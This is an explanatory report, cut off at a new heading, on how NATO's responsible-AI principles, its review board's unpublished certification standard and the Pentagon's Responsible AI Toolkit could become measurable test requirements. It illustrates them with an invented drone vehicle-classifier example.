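# Turning NATO's 2021 Principles of Responsible Use of AI into testable requirements

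## The principles and what makes a requirement testable

The NATO Principles of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence are six commitments about how the alliance and its member states, the Allies, develop and deploy AI. NATO published them in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. The strategy aims to lead by example in responsible use, speed up the adoption of AI, protect the alliance's AI technology, and guard against malicious use by others. The principles do not change existing legal obligations. They apply to every type of AI application throughout its life, and NATO presents them as a "baseline" because some Allies already had national principles.

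Lawfulness commits NATO and the Allies to developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law. Responsibility and accountability requires appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. Bias mitigation commits them to taking active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. The remaining principles, explainability and traceability, reliability, and governability, come closest to describing properties that an engineer could look for in a system, so they are the natural place to ask whether a principle can become a pass-or-fail test.

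NATO's *Innovation and technology* topic page, updated on 30 November 2026, still lists the same six principles. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 added that Allied testing facilities must be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and in accordance with the principles. To make that possible, somebody has to write down what would count as a failure. NATO had already set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (the Board) in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice.

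### Three principles, clause by clause

Some clauses of the three principles call for documents that a reviewer could inspect. Others call for behaviour that a tester could trigger and observe, and a few can't be checked either way until someone supplies a standard. The classification below is an illustrative reading of the text, not NATO's own.

| Principle | Clause | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
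| Explainability and traceability | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Nothing yet: who must understand what, and how well? |
| | "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" | Documents |
| | "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" | Documents showing that the mechanisms exist |
| Reliability | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Documents |
| | "subject to testing and assurance within those use cases" | Documents: records of the tests |
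| | "established NATO and/or national certification procedures" | Documents |
| Governability | "developed and used according to their intended functions" | Documents: a statement of the functions, and logs of use |
| | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Nothing yet: appropriate to what? |
| | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Behaviour, once someone has listed the consequences |
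| | "disengagement or deactivation of systems" | Behaviour |

The reliability principle is weaker than it looks because it requires testing for safety, security and robustness but sets no passing score. A project that tested its system thoroughly, found that it performed very badly and filed the results would have met that clause. The closest the principle comes to a pass mark is its mention of certification procedures, which the reader has to look up in another document.

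Governability contains the only clause that a tester could try immediately, by ordering the system to disengage and observing the result. But the clause gives no time limit, and it ties the order to "unintended behaviour", which nobody can recognise unless the intended behaviour has been specified first.

The term "appropriate" is also vague. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of military AI principles and found that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" "seem to raise as many questions as they answer". Liivoja suspects that the drafters had little choice, because a more precise statement about human involvement might not hold for every AI system. If so, the vagueness comes from covering all applications with one text, and the missing standard has to be set for each use.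 Brooks, of the US Defense Department, similarly defined responsible AI in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* as the step from general principles to "concrete actions, processes, metrics, and benchmarks" that suit each use.

Even a plain word like "reliability" needs defining before anyone tests for it. In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Anand and Deng (2023) found 26 states with AI principles that could apply to defence, and three meanings of "reliability" among them. Some states meant that tests show a system working as intended in the circumstances of its use. Others meant that users can carry on when the AI fails, and others meant the quality of the data. NATO's wording matches the first meaning. An Ally whose national principle is about carrying on after a failure could in good faith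 run quite different trials and also report them as tests of reliability.

### The American text behind the wording

NATO's drafters had few models to work from. In 2021 the United States was still the only country with ethical principles for military AI, according to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the American text of February 2020. That text was based on the October 2019 draft in *AI Principles* by the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, which wrote it after a 15-month study. Officials from "close partner nations" sat on a working group that assisted the committee, so some allied governments knew the material early. NATO acknowledges only that it built on "Allied approaches" and on work in international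 forums, but the wording of its reliability and governability principles shows that the American text was almost certainly the main source.

| | US draft, 2019 | US text, 2020 | NATO text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
| Qualities to test | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security and effectiveness" | "safety, security, and robustness" |
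| Certification | none | none | "established NATO and/or national certification procedures" |
| Working with people | none under this principle | none under this principle | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
| Stopping the system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" |

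For a tester, the largest difference is that NATO's reliability principle lists robustness instead of effectiveness. Effectiveness is how well a system does its job. Robustness is how well it keeps doing it when conditions change or an adversary interferes, and NATO's strategy cites the reliability principle when it discusses interference and sabotage. A vehicle detector that found a third of the vehicles in any light and from any height would be robust but close to useless. Read strictly, NATO's principle doesn't require a test of effectiveness. Any sensible test team would measure it too, but the obligation to do so has to come from the project's own requirements.

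NATO's text is looser than the American one about stopping a system. It introduces disengagement and deactivation with "such as", which makes them examples, so handing control back to an operator might also satisfy it. The 2019 draft allowed either a human or an automatic stop, while both later texts leave open who or what triggers the stop.

The wording on explainability has changed further. The US draft required "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The adopted US text changed this to "relevant personnel", and NATO's text doesn't specify a group. Testing understanding requires people to test, so whoever turns the NATO clause into a requirement must first choose them.

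The American principles are still in force, but the policy around them has changed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from the audit office of the US Congress, describes "Responsible AI" as the Department of Defense's approach to implementing its 2020 principles. But in January the department, now calling itself the Department of War (2026), issued a strategy memorandum which holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum orders the removal of "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation and certification, and tells the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. It does not repeal or mention the five principles. NATO's text does not change with the American one, but two organisations can now use the same sentence about testing and disagree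 considerably about how much testing it requires.

### An illustrative system, and the terms for testing it

The example used here is an imaginary system in which a classifier examines live video from a drone and flags vehicles for a human analyst, who decides what to do about them. The drone is unarmed, but it has a follow mode that keeps it on a flagged vehicle, so tests of the governability principle can include stopping a physical action. All the system's numbers, here and later, are invented for illustration. The type of system is realistic enough. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, works through three comparable scenarios in which AI helps a human observer interpret images.

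The classifier is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. Its developers collected pictures, marked the vehicles in them, and used an optimisation procedure to adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its output matched the marks.

Its *operating envelope* is the stated range of conditions for which its makers intend and test it: daylight, temperate terrain, one camera, and an altitude of 500 to 1,500 metres. A snowfield at dusk is outside that range. Writing down an envelope is easier than knowing where the system will actually fail. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car that uses learned image recognition to help keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. In rain and fog, the software detected nearby vehicles with less confidence, and in one scene it missed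 a vehicle altogether. They add that engineers generally have a poor understanding of where such failures begin.

A *testable requirement* specifies a property, a measure, a threshold, the test conditions and the required confidence, so that a test can show that the system failed it. An example for the drone could be: "In daylight, over temperate terrain, with the fitted camera at 500 to 1,500 metres, the classifier shall flag at least 90% of vehicles in view, shown with 95% confidence." The property is finding vehicles, the measure is the share flagged, and the threshold is 90%.

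The requirement includes a confidence level because a weak system can pass a small test by chance. Suppose the classifier finds only 75% of vehicles, well below the threshold, and a tester shows it ten, chosen independently. The chance that it flags at least nine, and so appears to meet the threshold, is 10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰, or about 24%.

The test conditions need the same care. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, which had 20 requirements written by engineers. The requirements had appeared satisfactory in simulation, but trials on a physical testbed exposed gaps.

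*Verification* is checking that a system meets its written requirements, for instance by running the classifier over test footage and counting the vehicles it flags. *Validation* is checking that the system, and therefore its requirements, serve the real purpose, for instance by testing whether analysts who use it spot more vehicles than analysts who don't. The drone requirement above shows why both are necessary. It sets no limit on false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every bush and shed as well as every vehicle would pass verification but fail validation, because analysts would soon stop using it.

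Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing the relation between these pieces. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes it from the computer scientists Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the surroundings, S for the specification of what the machine must do, and R for the requirements, which are what people want to be true in the world. The formula means that if D and S hold, R must follow. For the drone, D includes daylight and the fitted camera, S is what the classifier does with an image, and R is that the analyst is told about the vehicles. When D is false, R can fail even if the machine meets its specification. With a learned component, part of D is hidden because the behaviour depends on unstated assumptions about the training data. If every training picture happened to show vehicles on roads, "vehicles are on roads" may have become an assumption without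 anyone choosing it.

A certificate's value will depend largely on which of two kinds of standard it is based on. A *process standard* prescribes how an organisation must work, for example by requiring the developer to record every data set used in training. A *product standard* sets properties the product itself must show, such as the 90% detection rate.

### Why a learned component has no line-by-line specification

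The drone's follow mode could be ordinary software. Its specification might contain the line "when the analyst presses stop, end the follow", and a reviewer could find and read the instructions that carry out that line, then check which requirement every other instruction serves. A reviewer can't trace the classifier this way. Developers train a classifier because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel brightness, what distinguishes a lorry from a barn roof. Instead of a specification, they have labelled examples, which establish the right answer only for those pictures. The trained classifier is a very long list of numbers, and no single number corresponds to any requirement.

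In Miao and colleagues' self-driving car example, the requirement on the whole car is simple: its distance from the centre of the lane must stay below half the lane's width. The neural network that estimates that distance from a camera image has no comparable specification, not even a bound on its error. Without one, engineers lose the basis for writing unit tests for the network and for proving properties of the whole system from the specifications of its parts. Farrell and colleagues describe choosing between rule-based and learned AI as a compromise, because rule-based AI is often easier to inspect and verify, while learned AI usually scales better to large problems.

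A partial solution is to write a specification afterwards. Miao and colleagues use a "perception contract", a bound on the error in the network's estimate that is tight enough to keep the car safe. They estimate the bound from data, so its reliability depends on the data. In 45 simulated scenarios where the uncorrected car became unsafe, a correction based on such bounds restored safety in 33. They attribute the other 12 failures to the network's behaviour falling outside the estimated bounds.

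The difficulty also applies to whole systems that contain learned parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", in which the safety requirements for such systems are rarely given in complete, formal terms.

A classifier can rely on rules that nobody wrote, which a reviewer therefore cannot find in the requirements. In one scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, submarine software classifies boats seen through the periscope as military or civilian, and it returns an uncertain result for a fishing boat. A heat map of the image regions that influenced the result shows that the classifier had treated the boat's harpoon as a sign of a military vessel.

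## What NATO's review board was asked to produce and what it has published

NATO's reliability principle refers to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", but in mid-2022 NATO was still deciding how to certify AI. Nikos Loutas, then NATO's head of data and AI policy, told a London conference that NATO was considering "a specific board or committee" to look at how individual projects applied the principles, TechInformed reported. It was also considering "both process and technology standards", test centres, and software that could detect bias or stress-test a model. A technology standard could have required AI systems to have particular properties, so NATO had not yet ruled out fixed pass marks.

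Defence ministers agreed to establish the Board on 13 October 2022. NATO announced that the Board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard to help align new AI and data projects with the principles. At the time, NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis. Imagery analysis is close to what the imaginary drone's classifier does. NATO also approved its first plan for autonomous systems that month. According to NATO's summary, one goal of the plan is to give Allies and NATO bodies "clear pathways" for introducing such systems in accordance with the principles. Anyone following one would need to know what "in accordance" means in practice, which was the Board's job to work out.

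### The Board's mandate

NATO's published mandate lets each member state nominate one person to the Board. Nominees can come from government, universities, companies or civil society, and work in fields ranging from computer science to law and philosophy. The Board is supposed to build trust among the public, innovators and military users, and to give governments a forum for exchanging experience. Its main practical task is to turn the principles into standards and good practice.

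The resulting obligations fall mostly on the *NATO Enterprise*, meaning NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies.

| Output | NATO Enterprise | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkits for responsible AI | The Board writes them for its use | May use them |
| Self-assessments against the principles | Project owners complete them periodically | No duty |
| Certification standard | Must comply once the standard is out | May adopt it voluntarily |

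In a *self-assessment*, a project's team reviews its own work. The mandate doesn't set an interval for these reviews or require anyone outside the project to check the answers. The drone's developers could honestly report that they had tested the classifier thoroughly without noticing that all their test pictures, like their training pictures, showed vehicles on roads. Someone who hadn't collected the pictures would be more likely to notice this.

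Certification normally involves such an outsider, because it is a formal statement by an authorised body that a standard has been met. But the mandate doesn't name a certifying body. It leaves "NATO Enterprise stakeholders" to ensure compliance, which could mean an independent office or each agency vouching for its own projects. Certificates issued under these two arrangements would have very different value, even if the standard were the same.

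The mandate settled the question Loutas had left open by specifying that the certification standard "will be a process standard". For the drone, it could require the developers to test the classifier throughout its operating envelope, but it would probably not set a detection rate. This choice is practical because a single standard has to cover every AI project in the NATO Enterprise, and no detection rate makes sense for both a vehicle detector and a tool that looks for intrusions in a computer network. The Board was to draw on experience from NATO's own projects and on civilian practice.

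Manfred Boudreaux-Dehmer, NATO's chief information officer, said in the interview *Leading the Digital Charge* (2024) that the NATO Enterprise includes more than 50 entities, among them military commands, agencies, schools and research facilities. Only these entities have a duty to comply with the standard. It would apply to the drone if a NATO agency bought it, but an Ally's army buying the same drone would decide for itself whether to use the standard.

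Some Allies have less reason to adopt NATO's standard because they have built their own arrangements. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes Britain's. The ministry published five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and more detailed policy directives (JSP 936) in 2024. Seventeen British defence organisations, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, then each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. Each organisation must provide statements of ethical assurance, supported by evidence an auditor can check. The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves, and the ministry describes its implementation as still "at a formative stage". NATO's standard would mean a second set of paperwork for a country with its own arrangements unless the two matched, but a smaller Ally without them might gain much more from it.

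### The ban on unnecessary barriers

The mandate also limits how demanding the Board can be, since the Board's outputs must not "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". But a certification standard protects people only if some projects fail it or have to do extra work to pass, and it will be a barrier to those projects. The mandate includes no way to decide which barriers are necessary.

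Suppose the standard required the drone's developers to repeat all their tests whenever they retrained the classifier. That would catch an update that made the classifier better at finding lorries but worse at finding cars. It would also delay every update, including one that taught it to recognise a new type of camouflage. A commander waiting for that update might well call the repeated tests unnecessary, but an engineer who had seen a bad update reach users might disagree.

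Standards don't always slow adoption. The UK Ministry of Defence maintains that its policies speed it up, because they give people confidence that a system's developers worked carefully and show companies what the ministry wants. The ministry is judging its own policies, but its reasoning is plausible. A team that knows the requirements at the start can build the evidence as it goes, which takes less work than reconstructing it at the end.

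Still, the mandate probably pushes the Board towards a light standard. Allies can ignore a standard they find burdensome, so the Board has to keep the burden low if it wants them to use it. Producing documents is usually less work than running new field trials. A standard written under this pressure could easily require only that a test plan exist and let the project decide how difficult the tests are.

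### The 2023 deadline and the 2024 strategy

NATO (2023) announced that the Board had met on 7 February to start developing the standard and was due to complete it by the end of that year. The Board's members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, and Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO, took part as invitees. The standard would also cover "data exploitation", NATO's term for using its data, with or without AI.

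The announcement described the aim as turning the principles into "concrete checks and balances, notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". It mentioned traceability but not explainability, which is part of the same principle. That may only be shorthand, but traceability is easier for a process standard to handle because it mostly requires records, while explainability depends on whether particular people understand the system. The announcement also gave the standard a wider audience than the mandate had. The standard was now supposed to help "industries and institutions across the Alliance", so companies would need access to it.

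The deadline seems to have passed without any public announcement that the standard was complete. Nearly five months later, on 23 May 2024, a NATO adviser on data and AI gave an overview of the alliance's work. The slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), present "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices" as things for the Board to produce. The milestones they list for 2023 include a quantum strategy and a plan for carrying out NATO's digital transformation, but no certification standard for AI. Nguyen might have left out a finished technical standard, since most of the milestones are strategies and policies. But the list does include the creation of the Board, so the Board's first major product would have been a natural addition.

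Boudreaux-Dehmer's interview from the same year similarly describes the Board as a platform for exchanging best practices and for "standard establishment", and does not mention a finished standard. The omission is weak evidence, though, because the interview is a general one about NATO's computer systems and only one sentence is about the Board.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 is stronger evidence, since it sets out what the alliance still wanted to achieve. One outcome it lists is "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for putting responsible AI into practice. Some of these may already have existed, since NATO described the range as "growing". But NATO also still intended to develop a "baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certifying AI, and first had to learn more about which testers, laboratories and certification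 bodies were available. The published summary of the strategy does not mention the Board. Together, these documents make it unlikely that NATO had a complete certification standard in general use by the summer of 2024.

The revised strategy added a plan for places to test AI systems, which the Board's mandate had lacked. NATO wants "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape, using the test centres affiliated with DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which helps companies develop technology for defence. A process standard could be used to check that the drone's developers had a sensible test plan, while a test centre could fly the drone over a field of vehicles and count how many the classifier missed. The tests would take place under a variety of "technological, procedural and operational conditions", but the strategy doesn't set any pass marks or say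 whether a project would need a test centre's approval to go ahead.

The technology had also changed since the mandate. The revised strategy distinguishes AI designed for specific tasks from multi-purpose models that can write text and computer code, and it calls for NATO to use the newer technologies "as soon as possible" where they apply. Multi-purpose models make a general standard harder to write. The drone's developers can list the conditions in which their classifier has to work, but the owner of a multi-purpose model would struggle to do the same because staff can put it to a new use by typing a different request.

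### A NATO toolkit that is not public

The mandate's other main product, a toolkit, exists in some form. In November 2024 Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* quoted Matthew Johnson, who directed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, as saying, "We co-developed a version of the toolkit with NATO." Johnson's team and NATO had matched this version to NATO's principles and to its "data, life cycle, and some other things". The American original, an interactive checklist for people who manage AI projects, had been public since its release a year earlier, but Johnson said the NATO version was not publicly available.

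This is direct testimony from someone responsible for the work, so there is little reason to doubt that the toolkit existed, but it is less clear what became of it. Johnson named NATO as the partner but didn't specify the Board, describe any NATO project that had used the toolkit, or connect the toolkit with the certification standard. The Board could have built the standard into the toolkit, kept the two separate, or started using the toolkit before the standard was finished. Johnson hoped that aligned national processes would eventually let one country rely on another's certification. The countries involved would then need to see each other's criteria, but the criteria wouldn't have to be public.

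### Softer wording in 2026

In January 2026 NATO published the Alliance Digital Strategy, which sets the direction for its digital systems up to 2035. Its main sentence on responsible AI is that the use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the principles. The 2021 commitment was firmer. NATO restated it in the Board's mandate as a promise that every AI application NATO or an Ally builds or considers deploying "will be in accordance with" the principles.

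If the drone's classifier failed its tests at low altitude and its owners wanted to use it there anyway, the 2021 wording would require them to show that this use was still in accordance with the reliability principle. The 2026 wording would let them go ahead after discussing the principle and recording the discussion. The firm obligation, "shall", now applies to promoting and accelerating AI.

Despite this sentence, the new strategy does not withdraw the earlier commitment, and it covers information and communications technology, not every military use of AI. It also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among the alliance's priorities, which is close to the language of 2021. But the emphasis has changed, including in the strategy's measures of progress. These include improvements in operational effectiveness due to AI, but none of the indicators listed so far measures whether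 AI projects adhere to the principles. NATO plans to define more indicators later.

Unlike the Board's mandate, the strategy could also place a duty on Allies. It generally only advises them to follow its principles, but this advice becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks used for NATO-led operations. An Ally that connected its drones to such a network might have a duty concerning responsible AI that it would not have at home. But under the sentence quoted above, it would only have to give the principles "consideration", not necessarily meet them. The strategy mentions a "compliance mechanism" for NATO's digital rules without describing how it works, and it does not name the Board or its certification standard.

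Agreement among the Allies has weakened as well. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, concludes that the United States has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy" in its competition with China. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. The Board can't guarantee this because its standard is voluntary for every Ally, including the United States. A European buyer that wants a guarantee would have to negotiate it as part of the purchase.

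### The standard's status in December 2026

A search in early December 2026 found no public text, title or reference number for the certification standard, and no announcement that it had been completed. It also found no account of a pilot, no project that had received a certificate, and no statement by a national nominee or answer to a parliament about the standard's progress. The clearest public facts about the standard are still that the Board started work in February 2023 and was supposed to finish that year.

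McDermid's *Encoded Bias*, published by the NATO Association of Canada in 2026, treats the standard as unfinished. It says NATO is still developing a certification framework and has no overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation. McDermid is concerned that companies in DIANA's 2026 programme, some of which make autonomous drones and decision-making tools, are therefore developing military AI without NATO rules for measuring its bias. The article also mentions a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a framework for assessing AI systems against the principles, using an existing model for evaluating how automated systems handle uncertain information. The proposal suggests that NATO's researchers did not consider the assessment problem solved, but they could have been working on it even if the Board had finished, because a process standard doesn't need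 a method for scoring individual systems. McDermid, writing from outside NATO, also might not know about a restricted document.

The standard may still exist. NATO released only summaries of its two AI strategies, and the toolkit is publicly known only because Johnson mentioned it at a conference. The mandate requires the Board to make its toolkits available to Allies that want them, but not to publish them. The Board could have finished the standard in 2025 and sent it to NATO's agencies and national ministries without any public record. It could also have missed its deadline by years or dropped the idea of a separate standard in favour of the toolkit. The documents from 2024 make an early completion unlikely, but they don't show which of these has happened since.

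Keeping the standard private would work against the Board's first aim, which is to build trust, including with the public. If NATO announced that the drone had a responsible AI certificate, an outsider could not tell whether its developers had passed a difficult examination or filled in a form. A company hoping to sell the classifier to a NATO agency could not prepare for the agency's checks unless the agency told it what they were. For now, it would have to start from what individual Allies have published, such as the American toolkit or the British directives. The reliability principle partly allows this, since its "and/or" means a national certification procedure can be enough.

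## How to get from a principle to a measurable criterion

NATO's principles set no pass/fail thresholds, and NATO hasn't published a method for choosing them. The closest public substitute is the American Responsible AI Toolkit, because NATO worked with the Pentagon on a NATO version, which is unpublished. The American toolkit helps a project team decide what to measure, but the team has to set its own thresholds.

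### The American toolkit

The toolkit comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to the *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, its core is the SHIELD assessment, named after the initials of its six activities. The drone examples in the table are illustrative.

| Activity | What the project does | For the imaginary drone |
|---|---|---|
| Set Foundations | Identifies the relevant laws, principles and risks | Notes that a missed vehicle could endanger troops |
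| Hone Operationalizations | Decides how to measure whether it meets the principles | Chooses the share of vehicles missed |
| Improve & Innovate | Reduces the risks | Adds training pictures of vehicles parked off the road |
| Evaluate Status | Measures the results | Counts the misses in test footage |
| Log for Traceability | Checks the documentation and shares lessons | Records which footage the testers used |
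| Detect via Continuous Monitoring | Watches for declining performance in use | Compares flags with what ground patrols find later |

Teams track problems with *statements of concern*, which are short factual descriptions of a risk or an opportunity. They write these at the start and return to them throughout the project. A statement for the drone might be "The classifier may miss vehicles parked under trees."

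Every item in the assessment has assigned roles, which Brooks defines. The "responsible" person does the work, and the "accountable" person gives final approval. Others support the work, advise before a decision, or hear about it afterwards.

In *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, CDAO advises teams to deal with questions labelled "GATE" before moving to the next stage of development. But a gate can't stop a project, because the toolkit is voluntary and has no legal authority of its own. CDAO also says the web version doesn't store users' answers, so the office wouldn't learn from it that a project had ignored a gate.

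Many of the toolkit's questions are hard to fail. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes these: "What are the anticipated failures? How will these be detected?" Only a team that left the answer blank would clearly fail. The drone's developers could answer that the camera might break and that they would detect this when the screen went dark, without considering missed vehicles.

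Another question is "Is there a process for system rollback and/or stoppage?" A team could pass with only a written procedure, even if it took ten minutes to stop the drone or nobody had ever tried the procedure.

A question from a later stage begins "Has operational testing been performed to see whether the system works", and CDAO specifies that the tests should use the operational hardware. A team that skipped these tests would fail, but a team whose drone performed badly in them could still truthfully answer yes. NATO's reliability principle has the same weakness.

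The toolkit's closest equivalent to a pass-or-fail test is the question of whether the team has "sufficiently addressed" all its statements of concern, but the team decides what counts as sufficient. If the answer is no, the team should repeat the first two stages.

CDAO left these gaps partly on purpose. It expects projects to define the gates with their own measures and thresholds, because they know their field best, and it planned to suggest benchmarks for common uses in later versions. In the current version, for example, CDAO suggests that a project that detects and tracks objects implement part of the governability principle with tools that estimate whether the system is competent to judge a particular case. Such a tool could warn the drone's analyst that a snowy landscape looks unlike the training pictures, but the drone's team would still have to decide how many unfamiliar landscapes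 the tool must catch.

### The toolkit and its office in 2026

CDAO still exists, but responsible AI seems to have become a smaller part of its work. GAO reports that the Pentagon moved the office under its head of research and engineering in August 2025. Until then, CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary. CDAO's *Organization* page lists achievements from 2026, such as getting new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. On that page, CDAO promises "secure and responsible" systems but doesn't mention the toolkit or the Responsible AI Division, the team behind it.

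That team had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that officials thought the team was unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. In April, 29 of the department's 64 planned responsible AI tasks were still unfinished.

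HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of budget documents, shows a similar decline in the budget line that included the toolkit's pilot projects, from about $9.3 million in 2025 to a request for nothing in 2026. The Pentagon was consolidating its responsible AI funding at the time, so the money may have moved to another line.

The toolkit's website is still online, but some of its text dates from 2023 and describes a plan for 2024 as work for "next year". The Pentagon does not seem to have withdrawn the toolkit, though it probably isn't developing it much either.

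A toolkit also doesn't guarantee that projects write requirements. In the summer of 2025, more than a year after the toolkit's release, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's six responsible AI tenets, the priorities that guide how it applies its principles. GAO cautions that these ten projects can't represent the hundreds in the department. Lack of access to the tools may be part of the problem, at least for some users. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the same GAO report, mentions a Marine Corps response that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

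### Fixing the use and listing the harms

The work that CDAO leaves to each project can be done in seven steps:

1. Fix the use and the operating envelope.
2. List the harms.
3. Tie each harm to a clause of a principle.
4. Choose a measure.
5. Set a threshold and a confidence level.
6. Name who decides and who tests.
7. State what evidence closes the item.

This procedure is illustrative and does not come from NATO. The example applies all seven steps to the clause of the reliability principle that requires the safety, security and robustness of an AI application to be "subject to testing and assurance" within its use cases.

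Suppose an army wants to use the drone to check roads before supply convoys use them. The analyst reports any vehicles on the road or within 200 metres of it, and the convoy's commander decides whether to go. The envelope is the same as before.

A narrow envelope makes the test cheaper and easier to pass but permits fewer uses of the drone, while a wide one requires test footage from many more conditions. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* calls for "a complete set of situations and conditions expected", which no team can really provide. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a set of papers from the EU body that supports military cooperation, takes a more practical approach, advising developers to group possible situations into scenarios, justify the ones they test, and analyse the risks of those they don't. The flight log will show if the envelope is wrong. For example,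 if an army flies a third of its road checks at dusk, the test needs to cover dusk.

The list of harms can come from the team's own ideas, from past accidents, or from people who will depend on the system. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, recommend a database of military AI failures, similar to the records that aviation keeps. They also recommend structured discussions that include operators, engineers, lawyers and ethicists. For the road check, these sources might produce three harms:

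- The classifier misses a vehicle, the analyst reports the road clear, and the convoy drives into an ambush.
- The classifier flags so many bushes that the analyst starts ignoring it.
- The analyst trusts the classifier too much and stops watching the rest of the video.

Each of these describes a chain of events that someone could observe. "The system may be unreliable" does not, and the team will notice the problem as soon as it tries to choose a measure. A harm the team has left out is harder to notice, and the team may discover it only after an accident that matches nothing on the list.

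### Tying the harm to a clause

NATO's reliability principle covers safety but not effectiveness. A missed vehicle falls under this principle when troops drive down a road that an analyst reported clear, because the miss puts them in danger. The analyst's excessive trust in the AI system fits better under governability, which calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction".

Matching harms with clauses also helps to find gaps in the list. The reliability principle also covers security, but none of the three harms involves an enemy deliberately fooling the classifier, for instance by covering a lorry with patterned netting. The team should add that harm or explain why it can't happen. If a harm fits no clause, the team should still keep it as a separate requirement, because the principles don't cover everything that can go wrong.

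### Choosing the measure

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, would be a poor choice here. If one image in a hundred contains a vehicle, a classifier that never flags a vehicle is 99% accurate.

Counting the images in which the classifier misses a vehicle would be better, but still misleading. At 25 images a second, a lorry in view for a minute appears in 1,500 images, and a car in view for three seconds appears in 75. The lorry would count twenty times as much as the car, although either could be part of an ambush. The analyst needs only one flag for each vehicle, so the team should count the vehicles that the classifier hasn't flagged by the time they leave the picture.

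The team also has to decide how it will know which vehicles were there. If someone marks every vehicle they see in the footage, the count will miss the ones that are hardest to spot. Parking vehicles at recorded positions and then flying over them is more reliable.

If the measure is wrong, the classifier's score can improve while the analysts' reports stay just as bad. Even a good measure may cover only one harm, so a second harm needs its own requirement, such as a limit on false alarms per hour.

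### Setting the threshold and the confidence level

A team could base its threshold on what the best available classifiers achieve, on how well people do the job without one, or on how much harm the users will accept. For the road check, human performance is a good starting point. Suppose analysts who watch the video without the classifier miss 8% of the vehicles, and the army wants to halve that. A busy analyst might look only at the flagged images, and would then miss every vehicle the classifier misses. The classifier should therefore miss at most 4%.

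The 90% detection rate in the first section's example would be too low for this use. It allows the classifier to miss 10% of vehicles, so an analyst who relied on the classifier could do worse than one working without it. The 4% threshold may not be strict enough either. If there are 50 vehicles along a route, it allows an average of two misses per flight. The commander should see the threshold expressed as misses per flight before agreeing to it.

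At 95% confidence, a classifier whose true miss rate is above 4% of vehicles must have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. A higher confidence level would require a larger test.

The wording matters as much as the number, because it decides who has to prove what. Suppose a careless requirement let the classifier pass unless the test showed, with 95% confidence, that it missed more than 4% of vehicles. A classifier that missed two of ten test vehicles would then pass. The reason is that a classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 4% would miss two or more out of ten about 6% of the time:

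1 − 0.96¹⁰ − 10 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹ ≈ 0.06

Under that wording, a smaller test is easier to pass. The requirement should instead make developers show that the miss rate is low enough.

### Who decides, who tests and what closes the item

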